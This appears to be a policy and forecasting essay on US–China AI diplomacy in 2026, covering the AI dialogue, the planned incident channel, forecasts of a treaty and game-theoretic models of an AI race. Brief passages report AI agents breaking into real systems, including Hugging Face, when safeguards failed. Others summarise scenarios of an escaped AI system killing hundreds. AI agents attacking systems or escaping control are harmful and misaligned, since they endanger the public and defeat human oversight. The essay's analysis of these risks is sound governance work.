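China's foreign ministry put more weight on the relationship. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called AI exchanges "integral" to a constructive relationship of strategic stability and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for global AI governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing took a similar approach to the earlier Geneva talks, treating them partly as a pillar of the wider relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

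If Beijing still sees it that way, the dialogue depends heavily on the thaw. China suspended military talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue over something equally unrelated to AI.

### Two governments describe the September deal

The first exchange took place before the Washington summit and got little attention. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said on 24 September that officials had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University researchers had predicted after the May summit that AI talks run by trade negotiators would lean towards subjects such as export controls. Trade officials have the advantage of meeting often, but they are not best placed to decide what AI behaviour should prompt a call between the two governments.

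Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list. The White House published the American list in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it.

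| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
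| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are otherwise nearly identical, which suggests that negotiators worked them out together. This is an improvement on Geneva in 2024, when each government's account included a complaint about the other. The disagreement over whether the leaders adopted Trump's preferred name for AI is trivial, but treaty drafters would have to settle far harder definitions, such as what counts as a dangerous training run.

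Neither list defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. China's list put AI seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

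Two months later the channel still had no public rules. In his November speech Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

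The published wording does not settle whether Washington would have had to call Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in. American agents attacked a platform that Chinese developers also use, but the attack was not aimed at China and did not kill anyone. The conventions that followed Chernobyl also had loopholes, but they at least created a legal duty to give notice.

### What came out of Shenzhen

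Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice at their next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The exchange would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. It would be useful groundwork for verification, because inspectors need tests that both countries accept, but it would not let either country monitor what the other was building.

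The main AI result that Washington announced was about armed forces. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's quotes show his wording shifting from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and later to the launch of a "major military operation". A rule limited to major operations would let a drone choose a target in a skirmish without human involvement, which a rule about all military decisions would forbid.

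The Chinese account does not resolve this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint commitment and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

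The presidents could have put the commitment in writing that day, when they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called the declaration symbolic and noted that the three leaders had announced no plans for arms-control talks.

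The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less secure because only one of the two governments has described it. Neither government had published a list of results from the dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The race continued

The US was tightening restrictions on Chinese technology while it negotiated. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. Udinmwen notes that the US was also strengthening a ban on Chinese companies. In June, a directive on Anthropic's models had extended American export controls to AI models as well as chips.

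The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the summit. Asked whether this would affect the meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "closed" and exclusive circles in AI but confirmed that the two sides were still in contact about the summit (Zeng, 2026, China News Service). Beijing went ahead with it, so the relationship could evidently withstand some pressure.

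The two governments seem to have managed this by keeping the subjects apart. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's readout of the May summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology. The eight Chinese items from September do not mention chips either. Avoiding the subject probably helped the dialogue survive, but a limit on AI development would force them to discuss it.

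In the same interview Bessent gave another reason to doubt that the US could trade chips for an AI agreement. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. If that is right, permission to buy H200s isn't worth much to Beijing, and Washington would have to offer more powerful chips, which it is even less willing to let China buy. But an American official has an interest in making the controls look painless, so his account is weak evidence.

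Trump opposed limits throughout. When he announced the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen, while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

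This is close to what Tan's model predicts for a government that believes its rival's AI is more dangerous than its own. But the same officials set up a hotline, which suggests that fear can push a government to race and to communicate with its rival at the same time.

### Why it is a weak test

A clean test would compare periods with both an incident and a thaw, only an incident, only a thaw, and neither. The second half of 2026 is an example of only the first, since it had both. Spring 2026 is a rough example of warmer relations without a major incident, although the alarm over Mythos complicates it. The partial thaw of 2023 and 2024 is another, and it produced one dialogue meeting and a joint statement on nuclear weapons. The far more unusual events of 2026 produced a renewed dialogue, a planned hotline and a reported understanding on military AI.

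Apart from the hotline, the incidents of 2026 added little on paper to what existed under Biden. That comparison may understate their effect, because the Trump administration started out more hostile to AI rules than Biden's, and bringing a reluctant government back to roughly its predecessor's position is a real change. But part of the credit would belong to Mythos, and part to a trade truce that both countries wanted for other reasons.

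Five months without limits is too short a period to show that warning shots don't work. In June, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of limits before 2029 at 9%. Spread evenly over the 30 months that remained, this is about 1.5% for the first five. A forecaster who expected incidents and a thaw to triple the chance to 27% would have put it at 4.5% for the same five months. The chance of seeing no limits by December was therefore 98.5% under the first forecast and 95.5% under the second, so their absence barely favours the first.

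The absence of limits after five months counts more against someone who expected rapid action. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance of limits within a year of a warning shot would have given about a 25% chance of limits within five months. Seeing none should make that forecaster's view somewhat less credible, but doesn't refute it.

The result is more informative about notification. The previous estimate of a 50% to 60% chance of a firm notification agreement within two years assumed an incident that visibly harmed several countries. In 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel after much less harm. This is encouraging, but a firm agreement would also need a definition of an incident and a duty to report one. The next few months should show whether officials are working on either.

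### Did the forecasts move?

No group of people seems to have made the same forecast about a US–China agreement just before July and again in the autumn, which would be the best evidence of what changed. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Forecasting Research Institute both ran their 2026 surveys before July, so neither survey can show how experts reacted to the Hugging Face break-in, the Washington summit or the Shenzhen meeting. The Metaculus forecast of 9% also dates from June.

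Without a new survey, the earlier estimates give some idea of how much forecasts should have changed. They put the chance of a sustained thaw at 40%, and implied a 36% chance of a treaty by 2035 with one and 18% without. Three summits in seven months might justify raising the chance of a thaw to 50%, which would raise the overall chance of a treaty from 25% to 27%.

The break-ins also make a major incident by 2035 look more likely, because they showed that agents will attack real systems when safeguards fail. If the chance of such an incident is 40% rather than 31%, and an incident doubles the odds of a treaty, the overall chance of a treaty again rises from 25% to about 27%. Both increases partly reflect faster AI progress, so the total increase should be less than their sum. A forecast of about 28% seems reasonable, though small groups of forecasters differ from one another by more than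 this three-point increase.

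## Do forecasters assume that agreement comes only after a disaster?

In 2026, American and Chinese officials began discussing a hotline before the summer's break-ins. Many people who write about AI treaties expect the harm to come first. According to Tan, a common prediction is that a limited disaster will be a "Chernobyl moment" for AI and set off global cooperation. If forecasters build that prediction into their baselines, a 25% chance of a treaty by 2035 depends largely on the chance of a disaster, and it should fall for as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

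### Necessary, likeliest or merely helpful

Someone who says that agreement will come after a disaster could mean that a disaster is necessary, that it is the most likely route, or only that it would help. Each claim has different implications for the probabilities. As before, A is an agreement by some date and D is a disaster by the same date.

- If a disaster is *necessary*, P(A|not D) is zero. The baseline is then P(D) · P(A|D), so an agreement can't be more likely than a disaster.
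- If a disaster is the *likeliest route*, more than half of the probability of an agreement lies in futures with a disaster.
- If a disaster *helps*, P(A|D) is higher than P(A|not D), by any amount.

A disaster can make an agreement much more likely without being the most likely route to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 10% chance, and that an agreement has a 60% chance with a disaster and a 15% chance without one. The disaster quadruples the probability of an agreement, but futures with a disaster contribute only 6 percentage points to the overall probability of 19.5%, less than a third. If disasters were almost certain, nearly every agreement would come in a future with a disaster, even if disasters had no effect on diplomacy.

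### What the panel expected in mid-2026

No published survey includes a direct question about the chance of an agreement with no disaster first. The nearest substitute is the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In its early waves, the panel included AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

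A major event is one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Assuming it happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

The institute's summary states the condition for 2035 but doesn't repeat it for 2031, though it very probably applies to both. If one in four were the overall chance by the end of 2031, the experts would be expecting it to rise by only 6 percentage points over the next four years, which would be a strange forecast for a technology that is spreading quickly. If the condition applies to both dates, the experts' figures imply roughly a 16% chance of a major event by 2031 and 31% by 2035, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 18% and 35%.

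The panel's forecasts show that its members don't think governments wait for a disaster before restricting AI. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release by 2030, and the median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Even if every major event by 2031 led to a restriction, that would explain only about 16 of the 50 percentage points. The other two-thirds would have to come from governments acting without a major event.

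Their written reasons support this. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and to enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Neither is a disaster. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This came close to counting, but didn't because the company had already released the models.

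This is the best available evidence of what forecasters assume, because the same panel made both forecasts in the same few weeks. But it concerns restrictions on a release, which one government can impose on its own. The June directive was also aimed at foreigners, so it did little to advance an agreement with China.

### Trying the strict assumption on a treaty

For a treaty, the two forecasts have to come from different groups. Suppose that a treaty really does need a major event first, and take a baseline of 30% by 2035, which was the Metaculus forecast in July 2025. With the experts' 31% chance of an event:

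0.30 = 0.31 × P(A|D), so P(A|D) ≈ 97%

A treaty would have to be almost certain once 50 people had died, and few forecasters seem to believe anything close to that. Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance of an insufficient policy response after a million deaths. Even though an insufficient treaty would still count as a treaty, they are unlikely to be sure of one after 50 deaths.

The assumption that agreement comes only after a disaster fits earlier dates even worse. The Metaculus baseline for 2030 was 16% in autumn 2025, slightly above the 15.5% chance of a major event by 2031. The half-point difference means nothing with 22 forecasters. But even if the two numbers were equal, the assumption would require every major event to produce a treaty immediately.

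Governments also need time to negotiate, which lowers the limit further. If they took two years, only a disaster by 2033 could lead to a treaty by 2035. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2031 and 2035 gives about a 23% chance of a disaster by 2033, below even the lower baseline of 25%.

So the strict assumption doesn't fit these numbers. A more plausible forecaster might give a treaty a 50% chance if there is a disaster. On the 30% baseline:

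0.30 = 0.31 × 0.50 + 0.69 × P(A|not D), so P(A|not D) ≈ 21%

The disaster futures supply 0.155 of the 0.30, or about half. The results change with the baseline:

| Metaculus baseline for 2035 | Chance of a treaty after a disaster, if one is necessary | Chance without a disaster, if the chance with one is 50% | Share of treaty probability in futures with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (membership, autumn 2025) | 81% | 14% | 62% |
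| 30% (membership, July 2025) | 97% | 21% | 52% |
| 40% (signature, autumn 2025) | Impossible | 36% | 39% |

The 50% figure is on the high side. The earlier estimate of a 32% to 38% chance of a treaty after an incident, which uses the 25% baseline, would put only 40% to 47% of the probability in futures with a disaster. Disasters wouldn't cause all of those treaties, either. Even if disasters had no effect, 31% of treaties would fall in futures with one, because 31% of futures have one. Some of those treaties would also come a few years before the disaster, since a treaty on large training runs wouldn't stop every software failure in a power grid.

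On these figures a disaster helps, and whether it is the likeliest route is close to a coin toss.

### Who forecast what, and how large a disaster

The main weakness of this calculation is that it combines forecasts from two groups. Metaculus volunteers forecast the treaty in 2025, and the institute's panel forecast the disaster in 2026. The volunteers may think disasters much more likely than the panel does. If they gave a 60% chance of one by 2035, a 30% baseline would require only a 50% chance of a treaty afterwards, so the strict assumption would easily fit their forecast. The calculation therefore shows that "only after a disaster" is hard to reconcile with the panel's disaster forecast, but it can't show what any particular volunteer assumed.

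The threshold matters at least as much. An event that kills 50 people is about as deadly as a small airliner crash, and a crash caused by a faulty autopilot could meet the definition without alarming diplomats. Someone who says a treaty needs a disaster probably means something larger. But larger disasters are less likely, so the assumption fits the forecasts even worse. The 2023 workshop gave a 2% chance by 2030 to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 16% chance to a treaty by then, so such a catastrophe can't be a precondition for a treaty in its forecasts.

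If the threshold for a disaster is set low enough, the assumption holds but rules out almost nothing. To count as the "moderate" catastrophe that Aldred describes, an event only had to worry a senior official, and the workshop thought such an event so likely that almost any treaty would come after one.

Expert estimates for a wider range of harms are also hard to combine into one probability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm as large as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. If they always happened together,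 it would be 10%. The actual probability is somewhere in that range, and so is any upper limit it would place on the chance of an agreement that depends on a disaster.

The Metaculus question also counts weak treaties, such as one that only monitors AI development, and the two governments might sign one of those without a disaster. Binding limits could still need a disaster, and the panel's figures don't rule that out. If limits made up a third of the 25% baseline, they would have about an 8% chance by 2035. All of that 8% could come after a disaster if limits had a 27% chance once one had happened.

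One other forecast does count against the strict assumption. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance of limits before 2029. If the panel's risk of a major event is spread evenly up to 2031, the chance of one before 2029 is only about 7%. So the assumption seems to fail for limits too, unless these forecasters expected more disasters than the panel did or were thinking of very soft limits. A gap of two percentage points is weak evidence, but a forecaster who thought limits impossible without a disaster should have been well below 7%.

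### A risk awareness moment without a disaster

Oliver Guest's 2023 estimates can be read as endorsing the strict assumption. They concern a demanding agreement in which the United States and China would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance. Guest thinks it about 90% likely that such an agreement would require a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that the general public in at least one would need one too.

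But Guest defines the moment by how worried people are, whatever the cause, which could be an accident, an influential publication or a speech by someone politicians trust. Guest prefers the term to "warning shot" partly for this reason and partly because concern can build gradually. In 2023 Guest thought that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause had moved several audiences closer to such a moment, though none of these was a disaster. The alarm over Mythos in spring 2026 also arose without a disaster, and it reached officials in Washington and Beijing.

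The 90% is therefore a claim about fear. To estimate how many agreements would follow a disaster, a forecaster would also need to know how often fear on that scale comes from one. If every one of these agreements needed a risk awareness moment, disasters caused 60% of such moments, and agreements followed all of them equally often, 40% of the agreements would still come without a disaster.

Guest also expects fear to spread between the countries. He is around 70% confident that if American policy elites have a risk awareness moment, their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year. A disaster that everyone can see could cause this, but elites in one country may also take a danger more seriously because the other has started to behave cautiously.

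Weaker agreements might not need any of this. Guest suggests that governments could justify regulating some training runs by citing concerns they already have, such as geopolitical competition. This is another reason to expect that a treaty reached without a disaster would be modest.

Fear isn't enough to bring about an agreement either, because people who learn more about the risks may also learn more about the benefits and decide that the gamble is worthwhile.

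### Disasters as a plot device

Scenario writers often use a disaster to get from today's politics to a treaty, and readers can easily mistake this for a forecast. For example, the organisers of the 2023 workshop had written four outlines of the world in 2030. In one, "The Pause Perdures", society had chosen to limit AI because of both expert consensus and "some minor AI-related disasters". One group then wrote the AI blackmail story to try to explain how this choice came about.

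The other outline with strong international control, "Gatekeeper", doesn't mention a disaster. In it, a multinational non-governmental organisation runs the only superintelligent system, which supports a global agreement and an agency like the IAEA to stop anyone building a rival. The remaining two outlines have a disaster but no agreement. The human population is falling in one, and humans are extinct in the other.

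*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* ends with three short stories, and only the loss-of-control story described earlier depends on a disaster. In it, an escaped AI system takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people before governments act.

In the second story, the agreement comes before anyone has died. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to race to superintelligence and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a war that could turn nuclear, the two governments sign a mostly one-sided agreement under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. China might receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains in return. The story is set in early 2026, and no such system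 appeared then, but a large enough American lead could have the same effect later.

The last story has neither a disaster nor a threat of war. An American company solves the main technical problems of keeping advanced AI under control, then assigns a superhuman system to set up global monitoring.

A disaster lets a writer explain in a sentence why a reluctant government changed its mind. Ten years of committee meetings could produce the same treaty but would make a worse story. Each added detail also makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because that detail might not happen. The workshop's participants evidently distinguished vividness from probability, since they thought a treaty unlikely by 2030 and a moderate catastrophe very likely.

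### Experts who say only a disaster will do

Some experts come close to saying that a disaster is necessary. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety, but the word "only" comes from the reporter's paraphrase. In the direct quotation, Russell was passing on the view of an unnamed AI chief executive, who thought such a disaster would be the best case "because that would get governments to regulate". Russell also appealed to governments to recognise the risks early, which would be pointless if they could act only after a disaster. Domestic regulation is also easier to achieve than a treaty with a rival.

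The law professor Simon Chesterman goes further, writing in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

These examples are real, but they don't show that a crisis is necessary. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a gap that long counts, almost any institution can be matched to an earlier crisis. World wars are also very different from an event that kills 50 people, and a new world order is a much larger outcome than a treaty between two countries. The Antarctic Treaty and SALT I both limited what rivals could do, and neither needed a catastrophe. Chesterman notes that governments' attitude to AI red lines was starting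 to change by mid-2026 because of worries about cybersecurity after the release of Mythos.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are more careful. They say that rapid progress may need a crisis and that durable regimes "rarely" emerge through foresight alone, but they allow for limited coordination in narrow areas without a crisis. This is closer to calling a crisis the most likely route than to calling it necessary. Their three case studies, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, can help explain why some crises lead to better rules than others. Since all three are crises, they can't show what governments do without one.

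### Those who want agreement first

People who argue against waiting for a disaster often recommend early action rather than predict it, so a reader could agree with them and still expect governments to wait. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls on governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, proposes an international agency that would build on the existing network of national AI institutes and needn't begin with a universal treaty.

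*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could push governments toward a moratorium on superintelligence as they come to see losing control of AI as more damaging. Its main evidence is that, after the expert warnings of 2023, Britain hosted the first global AI summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, and several governments had agreed by May 2024 to link their new AI safety institutes.

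Chesterman draws the opposite lesson from the same few years. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the next big summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Many attendees described it as more of a trade show. Warnings alone did get governments to meet and set up new bodies, which is more than we would expect under the strict assumption that agreement comes only after a disaster, but none of this produced binding limits.

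The design of an agreement also affects whether governments will accept it before a disaster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a two-stage agreement that imposes restrictions from the start, while governments work out how prepared they need to be before relaxing them. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed no binding limits at first. The paper's reason for reversing this order is that AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did. Starting with restrictions makes sense as a safety measure, but it gives up the easy first step that governments took before anyone had reported the ozone hole.

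Changing interests may matter more than either disasters or warnings. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, notes that the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, despite its cost to the victors. It paused with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht uses the case to argue that the conditions for a preventive AI agreement may never come together. The Council on Foreign Relations' respondents were less pessimistic. Brandt and Segal report that a large majority thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and 44% expected the same of protests against AI, though another 35% thought protests would have little effect.

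## Do short AI timelines make governments more or less willing to agree?

Governments' interests will also change as transformative AI gets closer. Short timelines make both the rewards of winning and the danger of losing control feel immediate, and it isn't obvious which would matter more to the US or Chinese government.

### Forecasts from 2028 to 2050

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April–May 2026 survey of the institute's panel. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

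The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which implies roughly 20% and 40% overall.

Others expect it much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median forecast of the end of 2028 for AI taking over all AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better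 than any human expert before 2029.

| Who | Asked in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July | AI does all AI research | Median end of 2028 |
| Patel | November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts | April–May | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

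The panel's definition of AGI is so strict that AI could transform the world before meeting it. Experts who were asked about impact instead gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. The panel also answered before the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind.

### Why urgency could help

Officials find it easier to fear something they have seen, as the alarm over Mythos showed in spring 2026.

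Fear of losing control also gives a government a reason to restrain itself. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that nuclear weapons are far less dangerous to their owner than advanced AI would be, because an arsenal is very unlikely to turn on the country that built it and a president can't use one to win a domestic power struggle. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. These assumptions make racing attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, if they hold, a race also raises the risk of a war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but fears that the other won't.

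Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AGI race could completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation could deliver most of the promised benefits at much lower risk.

If timelines are short, governments would also have to decide on an agreement while few others could undermine it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research.

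These advantages shrink with time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves runs below 10²² unmonitored. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could use an unmonitored run to reach the capability that takes a banned run today. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and a government that wants limits has a reason to act soon.

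### Why it could make governments less willing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against a treaty in 2024. He accepts that governments will take AI seriously, but wrote that a government worried enough about safety to want a deal would also see that its economic and military position was at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which disputes this view, quotes his warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Aschenbrenner also thinks any agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

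A leader might also hope to win the AI race before the talks finish. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, so a government that expected decisive AI within two years could join talks while it kept building.

Governments would probably become more secretive too. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist today, but think governments may build them once they see what superintelligence would mean for their power. Each government would then have less reason to believe the other's promises.

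If timelines are short, officials would have less time to learn. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) concludes that cooperation depends on whether both governments share an assessment of the risks and can verify each other's commitments. Two bureaucracies that have only just begun to discuss how to test a model are unlikely to meet both conditions within a year.

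### When does holding back pay?

Abraham and colleagues model how these pressures combine. Each of two countries chooses to develop AGI carefully or to race, which means moving faster by spending less effort on reducing risk. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of developing it first. If only one races, that country is more likely to be first. If either races, both face the expected harm from a disaster.

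Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. The runner-up gets nothing, and each country loses 200 in a disaster. While transformative AI is far off, winning is worth 20 and racing carries a 1% risk of disaster. Once it is close, winning is worth 100 and the risk is 22%.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff to this country, AI far off | Payoff to this country, AI close |
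|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10 | 50 |
| Races | Careful | 16 | 46 |
| Careful | Races | 0 | −34 |
| Races | Races | 8 | 6 |

When AI is far off, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When AI is close, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (50, against 46 for racing). It still races if it expects its rival to race (6, against −34 for being careful), so an agreement can hold but isn't guaranteed. Unlike in Tan's "suicide region", the severity of a disaster matters here, because both countries can hold back.

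Restraint is worthwhile once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the expected gain from racing alone:

risk × 200 > (0.9 − 0.5) × value of winning

Racing is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4% when winning is worth 20, or below 20% when winning is worth 100. At the higher value, both countries would still race if the risk had risen only to 15% as AI approached. Short timelines therefore make restraint more attractive only if the risk grows faster than the value of winning.

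Abraham and colleagues also model the countries investing over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. They conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because ordinary returns on AI then matter more. But their formula implies this only if the prize outweighs the risk and being careful earns better returns in the meantime. In the "close" example above, the risk outweighs the prize by 4. If racing also earns an extra 1 per round in ordinary profits, each country races for those profits when the chance of AGI per round is below 20%, and holds back when it is higher.

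### What a lead of a few months changes

Suppose the two countries in the example are not evenly matched, and one would win 80% of the time if both were careful. As before, racing alone multiplies a country's odds of winning by nine. With AI close, the leader could raise its chance from 80% to 97%, but that gain is worth 17 and the expected loss from racing is 44, so it holds back. The laggard could raise its chance from 20% to 69%, a gain worth 49, so it races, and the leader then has to race too.

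Both end up worse off than if they had stayed careful. The leader gets 36 instead of 80, and the laggard gets −24 instead of 20. But the laggard would gain only about 5 by cheating, so the leader could remove the temptation with a modest payment that stops if the laggard races. Tariff relief for China might work as such a payment.

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* produces the same pattern from different assumptions. If racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and the winner takes everything, its formulas imply that evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If one country's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning, the threshold falls to 0.4 for the leader but rises to 2.8 for the laggard. An evenly matched country would pause while its rival raced only if losing control were at least about nine times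 as bad as winning is good.

That model also suggests that countries are more inclined to race when they are surer what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling their uncertainty in the model lowers the threshold for evenly matched countries from 1.6 to 0.8. Governments that see superintelligence coming into reach would no longer have this uncertainty as a reason for caution.

A lead helps an agreement in one way, by giving the leader time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind that gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses, those discoveries run out, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

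Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after two years the follower's catch-up time falls below six months. In Gan's main example, neither country has enough reason to keep paying for the necessary monitoring after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 32 months. Gan takes many of the inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact timing.

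In June 2026, 49 Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be about two months on each of three measures, much less than Gan's six months. China would have less to gain from cheating than a country far behind would, but the United States would have less time to respond if China cheated.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for a halt

Scher and colleagues at the institute want governments to halt development well before AI looks dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a dangerous system. Once a model can automate much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, since people could use the model to find training methods that need less computing power. Governments would then also have to control how people run existing models, which would require more invasive inspections.

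They want both countries involved because neither could stop the race alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A US–China halt that no one enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They would keep the restrictions until the safety problems are solved, possibly for decades.

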